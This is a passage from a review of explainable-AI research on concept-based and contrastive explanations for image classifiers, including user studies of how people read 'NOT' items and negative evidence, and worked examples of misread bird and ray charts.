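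Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained how a network rated the risk of company invoices. Experts accepted the pertinent negatives for 94.7% of 45 invoices. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was a vendor in a high-risk country. Adding the pertinent negatives always changed the prediction in all their experiments. This result was nearly guaranteed because the search keeps only additions that change the prediction.

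Absence is easy to define for invoices, where each feature is either true or false, and for white digits on a black background. For colour images, the paper suggests treating the most common pixel value as "no signal". Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels can carry meaning in natural images, so a network might be responding to the black itself.

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, define addition in terms of named attributes. For photographs of faces, they train a classifier for each attribute, such as glasses or a moustache, and use an image generator to search for a similar face that the network being explained puts in another class. The search penalises any drop in an attribute's score and favours raising as few scores as possible. It produces a realistic picture and a short list of the added attributes.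 But the list can be wrong if an attribute classifier responds to the wrong features. For example, if the "lipstick" classifier responds to other parts of a face, the list can include lipstick when something else changed the prediction.

*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that leads to a different prediction. Designers can therefore use existing search methods. Hesse and colleagues criticize many counterfactual methods for images because they swap one piece of a picture for another. If exchanging a setter's snout for a spaniel's changes the prediction, the cause may be the missing setter snout or the added spaniel snout. Allowing only additions avoids this ambiguity when the background is empty, as it is around a handwritten digit.

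### Minimal sets of concepts to erase

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* tests concepts by erasing them from a network's activations. Erasing a minimal contrastive set of concepts changes the prediction. Keeping a minimal abductive set preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased.

In the woodpecker example, erasing a concept means setting its normalised score to zero:

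| Concepts kept | Woodpecker's lead over the finch | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | +2.35 | Woodpecker |
| Rosy breast, spotted wings | +1.95 | Woodpecker |
| Red head, spotted wings | +0.25 | Woodpecker |
| Spotted wings | −0.15 | House finch |
| None | +0.10 | Woodpecker |

Erasing both the red head and the rosy breast changes the prediction, but erasing either one alone does not, so together they form a minimal contrastive set. The paper adds a sign to each concept, so this set would read "red head (+), rosy breast (−)". One of its published sets, for pictures of ships, is "bay (+), countryside (−)". The minus sign means the picture's score for that concept was below zero, as with a NOT label.

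To erase a concept from an ordinary network, the method translates the network's activations into CLIP's vector space, adjusts them until their similarity to the concept is zero, translates them back and runs the rest of the network. The paper compares three ways of making the adjustment. One of them rebuilds the activations from a small number of concepts. For VGG19, this often changed the prediction before anything had been erased, so the researchers had to leave it out for that network. The tool for removing a concept can therefore disturb the network itself, which is one of the problems in the dispute over deletion tests.

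To avoid checking every combination of concepts, the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. The last two rows of the table violate this assumption. With every concept erased, the prediction is woodpecker, but restoring the spotted wings changes it to finch. The assumption can fail whenever an image contains evidence against its own class.

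The researchers tested this assumption by restoring random concepts to abductive sets. For the eight groups of images with enough data, the prediction stayed the same in between 52.5% and 99.1% of cases, so the abductive sets are often sufficient but not guaranteed to be. The minimal contrastive sets don't depend on the assumption, because if erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, the method reports that part as a smaller contrastive set instead.

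Most images have many minimal sets. For cars classified by a ResNet-18, one version of the method found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive sets per image. Many sets recur across images, and in most groups ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets did.

Some of the common sets are strange. For correctly classified ships, one of the five most widely applicable sets was "boat, sausage, wreck, sea". CLIP, the classifier in this case, may use an irrelevant feature, or the direction for "sausage" may overlap with something else in pictures of ships. Erasing that direction changes the activations in the same way in both cases, so the test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

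## How do people read positive and negative items?

There is little direct evidence on how people read NOT items, because the largest user study of the Label-free model left them out. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers only concepts with both a positive score and a positive weight, "to avoid confusion". They evidently expected people to misread other items, but the study could not test this.

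### What crowdworkers preferred

The crowdworkers compared the Label-free model's explanations with those of three other models on 350 ImageNet photographs. Three workers judged each pair, which gave 3,150 comparisons. Workers could call one explanation slightly or clearly more reasonable, or call both equally reasonable.

| Label-free model compared with | Preferred the Label-free model | After removing unreliable workers |
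|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.2% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary network with a sparse final layer | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| Label-free model with a dense final layer | Little difference | Little difference |

The last column excludes everyone who contradicted themselves at least once, for example by calling two explanations equally reasonable and then explaining why one was better. Excluding them changed the results considerably, so many of the original answers were probably careless.

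Oikarinen and colleagues expected people to prefer the sparse version of their model, but people did not. The researchers suggest this is because the top five concepts are often similar in both versions, even though those concepts explain far more of the decision in the sparse one. The workers saw only the concepts' names, so they could not have noticed this difference.

The reasons workers gave for their choices support the same conclusion. They selected "more relevant to the image" about 80% of the time, "more relevant to prediction" 60% and "more informative" only about 30%. A list that fits the image can be plausible without being faithful to the model, and a worker could choose between two lists without understanding either model.

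Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar study of VLG-CBM, with 200 photographs for each comparison and three raters per photograph. A score of 5 meant VLG-CBM's explanation was strongly more reasonable, 3 was a tie, and 1 meant the other model's was strongly more reasonable. VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against the Label-free model and 3.38 against LM4CV.

The standard deviation was 1.54 in both comparisons. Ratings spread evenly over the five options would have a standard deviation of 1.41, so many raters must have chosen each of the two extremes. If the 600 ratings in each comparison were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.06. VLG-CBM's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the disagreement among raters.

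It is unclear whether these raters saw NOT items. Srivastava and colleagues write that they followed the earlier study's practice, which would mean leaving NOT items out, but they describe the lists only as the top five contributing concepts. If NOT items were included, the Label-free model's lists would have had about one each and VLG-CBM's almost none. Some of VLG-CBM's lead could then reflect the raters' dislike of negated phrases.

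### Ratings of single concepts

Other studies ask people about the concepts themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues had three workers rate each of their ImageNet model's 4,505 concepts by comparing its name with the ten pictures that scored highest on it. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for automatically named units of an ordinary network. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each concept came from, and their averages were lower, at 3.66 and 3.30 respectively. The raters saw only high-scoring pictures, so their ratings are not evidence for the NOT items.

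Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers how interpretable the unnamed concepts in their model were, again using the ten highest-scoring pictures. They rated these concepts well above the channels of a similar network without the concept layer. Maps of where each concept was active raised the ratings further, by about half a point for concepts from early layers. The study did not show volunteers how much each concept contributed to a class score.

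*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) comes closer to testing whole explanations. In its study, 39 volunteers saw a photograph, the prediction and the top concepts, then rated whether the concepts were visually identifiable, faithfully described the image and had a causal link to the predicted class. The full method did better than versions with less carefully chosen concepts.

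In that study, "faithfully" means faithful to the picture, so a list could get full marks without matching what the model computed. A correct NOT item would also lose marks on the first question, as in METU ImageLab's study.

### Testing whether explanations help

The *HIVE* (2021) framework tests explanations by showing participants a prediction with its explanation and asking them to decide whether the prediction is correct. An explanation that looks convincing but does not help people catch the model's mistakes would fail. This matters because explanations of single predictions are vulnerable to confirmation bias, as Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues note in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. People favour information that fits what they already believe and disregard the rest.

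*Clarity* (2026) describes a study of this kind that included evidence against the class. Participants saw up to 70 concepts, with supporting ones in green and opposing ones in red, and judged whether the model was correct. Some models produced short lists of mostly relevant concepts, while others produced a mixture of green and red that made the classification look arbitrary. Participants could do this task by checking only whether the green concepts suited the class, so a correct answer does not show that they understood the red ones.

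*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and Marconato, August 2026) is the largest test of whether concept explanations help people make decisions. It reports two studies with 705 participants and 6,959 observations in total. In each study, people worked with a concept bottleneck model on a task with two possible answers, and they could change the model's concepts to see how the prediction changed.

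The explanations and interventions helped only when people found the task difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people interacted actively with the model. Bogani and colleagues also warn that inaccurate concept detection may undermine users' trust. The need for easily identified concepts suggests that NOT items may help less than positive ones, since checking them means searching the picture for something that should not be there. Bogani and colleagues do not report this themselves.

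### Do people read the signs correctly?

The most direct findings come from explanations that use the weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) calculates this weight like the points on a naive Bayes nomogram, by comparing the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis and under an alternative. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight is ln 2 = 0.69. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight supports the alternative, which can be all the other classes or a single one.

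When there are many classes, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain the prediction in steps. A medical explanation might first show why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is flu rather than another viral disease. If each step rules out half of the remaining classes, explaining a prediction among 200 bird species would take about eight steps.

In a test of these explanations, ten machine-learning practitioners worked through a 40-minute tutorial and then used bar charts to explain how a model had sorted news articles into six categories. Blue bars showed evidence for a category and red bars evidence against it.

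Most participants answered the questions correctly, but some confused negative evidence with negative feature values, and two gave wrong answers as a result. A reader of a concept chart makes the same mistake by taking "NOT rosy breast" as evidence against the woodpecker. The sample is small, but these participants had professional experience and a tutorial. Casual readers of a chart have neither, so they might well make the mistake more often.

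Seven of the ten also struggled with prior probabilities, which describe how likely each class is before anyone looks at the evidence. The intercept on a concept chart plays a related role and may be just as hard to interpret.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found other difficulties with LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools for explaining predictions. LIME's charts showed that a feature lowered the probability of the predicted class, but not which class gained. SHAP's charts showed this too, but eight participants found them very confusing, and one complained of "too many bars and numbers". The charts also changed scale from one example to the next, so a feature could get a long bar even when all the contributions were small. These eight participants still did better than others on one of the tasks, so people who find a chart confusing don't necessarily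 misread it.

People have particular trouble with signs that go against their expectations. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words with a surprising effect on a model that classifies texts as positive or negative. With the basic display, participants judged the direction of the effect correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They did significantly better when the display also showed how often the word appeared with each label. The study deliberately used unintuitive words, so people would probably do better on ordinary ones. Concept charts can contain similar surprises, such as a red crown that counts against a woodpecker because "a red head" already covers the same evidence.

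### Showing evidence for every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes an approach to decision aids that he calls evaluative AI. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system lists the evidence for and against it, possibly in comparison with a rival hypothesis. In Miller's view, the system should not necessarily recommend an answer.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested it with 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, based on six features such as age and location. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price range it referred to. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no prediction.

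| Measure | Prediction with evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence for all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence in an answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and people get them by being confident only when they are right. The third group did significantly better than the other two and took about as long, but the improvement was modest. Someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of the three groups did.

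The researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours displays that make people more sceptical. Suppose the model had been right 90% of the time and participants had followed or rejected it at the same rates. The first group would then have answered at least 0.9 × 82.2% = 74.0% of the questions correctly. The third group would have reached at most

0.9 × 75.6% + 0.1 × 46.7% = 72.7%

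even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had found the right answer. With a reliable model, a plain recommendation could therefore lead to more correct decisions.

The second group saw signed evidence but did not know which option it supported, and disagreed with correct predictions more than twice as often as the first group. In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices in writing. Those who did not know which price the evidence referred to often ignored it and relied on the features of the house. A concept chart should therefore name the class next to the signs, especially if it explains a class other than the predicted one.

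The written answers also show people using negative evidence well. One participant, undecided between a low and a medium price, noticed that the age of the house was strong evidence against "low" and wrote that "this pushed me towards medium". People who saw evidence for all the options also recognised when two of them were almost equally well supported.

Misleading evidence can still lead people to the wrong answer when the display is complete. For one house, the display showed only positive evidence for "medium" and strong evidence against "high". Every participant who saw this display chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

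These experiments used only three classes, and the facts about each house were known. In a concept model, the score for "rosy breast" may itself be wrong, and nobody could compare the evidence for 200 species side by side. Applying the results to bird charts is therefore an extrapolation.

### A version for skin images

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents the same kind of display for images of skin lesions. A user uploads an image and chooses one of seven diagnoses, and the program lists concepts with each one's weight of evidence for or against that diagnosis. One version uses eight unnamed concepts and illustrates each with a marked region of the image and five training examples. Another uses 12 named concepts from a dermatology checklist.

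The named concepts include pairs such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks", and "typical pigment network" and "atypical pigment network". With these pairs, as with "white breast" and "rosy breast", the display can show either state in positive terms.

On 140 test images, the original network had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 80.3%, compared with 80.6% for the version with unnamed concepts and 79.5% for the named version. Adding the display therefore reduced this network's accuracy little, if at all. The researchers did not run a user study and left evaluation by medical experts for later. Their demonstration shows that presenting evidence for and against each diagnosis is feasible for medical images, but not that doctors read the evidence correctly or make better diagnoses with it.

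### What psychology suggests about absent features

Older psychology experiments suggest why NOT items might be difficult, although none used concept explanations. In 1961 Peter Wason asked people to judge statements about odd and even numbers and found that they took longer over negative statements than affirmative ones. Herbert Clark and William Chase found the same in 1972 with sentences about a picture of a star and a plus sign. True negative sentences, such as "the star isn't above the plus" when it is below, took the longest. A correct NOT item has the same form. If the result carries over to concept explanations, people will need more time to check "NOT a rosy breast" than "a red head", and those in a hurry may skip the NOT item.

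People also find it harder to learn from a missing feature than from a present one, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Jenkins and Sainsbury first described it in pigeons. In 1980, Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported it in adults who had to work out which patterns were correct. The participants learned the rule much more easily when a distinctive symbol marked the correct patterns than when it marked the incorrect ones.

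For bird charts, this suggests that someone who studies many explanations may learn that woodpeckers have red heads but not that a missing rosy breast separates them from house finches. Removing NOT items would make the charts easier to read but would not help people learn this distinction.

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed major causes, people should have given much more weight to "all other problems", but they raised their estimates far too little. Readers of a concept chart may similarly give too little weight to the line for "other concepts", and they may not notice if the chart omits it.

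Training could reduce these difficulties. Doctors routinely use the absence of a symptom to rule out a disease, so they may be more comfortable with NOT items than crowdworkers are. This is also an untested guess.

### Misreading a published list

One of the Label-free lists that Srivastava and colleagues published explains the prediction for a bird with brown spots on a white breast. All the numbers in the list are positive, so every item supports the predicted species. The last column gives a clearer wording.

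| Published item | Contribution | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| NOT dark wingtips | 2.07 | Supports: "dark wingtips" scores below average |
| White breast with brown spots | 1.93 | Supports: "white breast with brown spots" scores above average |
| NOT a dark brown or black color | 1.25 | Supports: "dark brown or black color" scores below average |
| Yellow feet | 1.12 | Supports: "yellow feet" scores above average |
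| NOT long, blue-gray wings | 0.81 | Supports: "long, blue-gray wings" scores below average |
| Sum of other concepts | 5.12 | Remaining evidence for and against, added together |

A reader who takes NOT to mean "evidence against" would subtract three of the items and get 1.93 + 1.12 − 2.07 − 1.25 − 0.81 = −1.08. The five items would then seem to oppose the prediction, although they add 7.18 to the score. Writing "supports" or "opposes" next to each item should prevent this misreading. Participants in the house-price experiment handled evidence for and against a named option well, but their display had no NOT items, so the experiment doesn't test this wording.

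"NOT dark wingtips" also sounds like a fact about the bird, although the wingtips may just be out of view. "Scores below average" is more accurate, and "wingtips not visible" would be better still if the model could detect that. None of the studies described here compares these wordings.

A reader might also conclude that birds of this species never have dark wingtips. To prevent this, the display could show how common dark wingtips are in this species and in others. This remedy worked for surprising words in the sentiment study, though the evidence is strongest for words that people could not interpret unaided.

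The list doesn't show which other species the lack of dark wingtips rules out. An item such as "unlike its closest rival, no dark wingtips" would make this clear. The house-price experiment supports showing evidence for competing options, but it had only two rivals for each answer. A reader may also overlook the last line, which combines the remaining contributions and makes up 42% of the total. Splitting that line into positive and negative sums would show whether they offset each other.

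Negative numbers cause a different error. Schrodi and colleagues print the contributions for a picture of an electric ray that their model mistook for a stingray. Three concepts appear on the lists for both classes:

| Concept | Concept score | Electric ray | Stingray | Electric ray minus stingray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dotted ray skin | 2.45 | +0.89 | +1.67 | −0.78 |
| Dotted ray skin | 1.30 | +0.62 | −0.93 | +1.56 |
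| Blue/green dots | 5.87 | +0.59 | +1.77 | −1.18 |

A reader who sees only the stingray list might take "dotted ray skin, −0.93" to mean that the model found no dotted skin. The concept score is positive, so the model did detect dotted skin, and this counted against the stingray. Adding "detected" to the item would prevent this misreading. The last column shows that this concept favoured the correct answer, while the other two favoured the stingray by more.

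Better wording can't resolve everything in this example. "Blue dotted ray skin" supports the stingray and "dotted ray skin" opposes it, although the two phrases describe almost the same thing. A display could add their contributions, which gives +1.51 for the electric ray and +0.74 for the stingray. Readers would then see that dotted skin as a whole favoured the electric ray, but not that the model treated blue dots differently from other dots.
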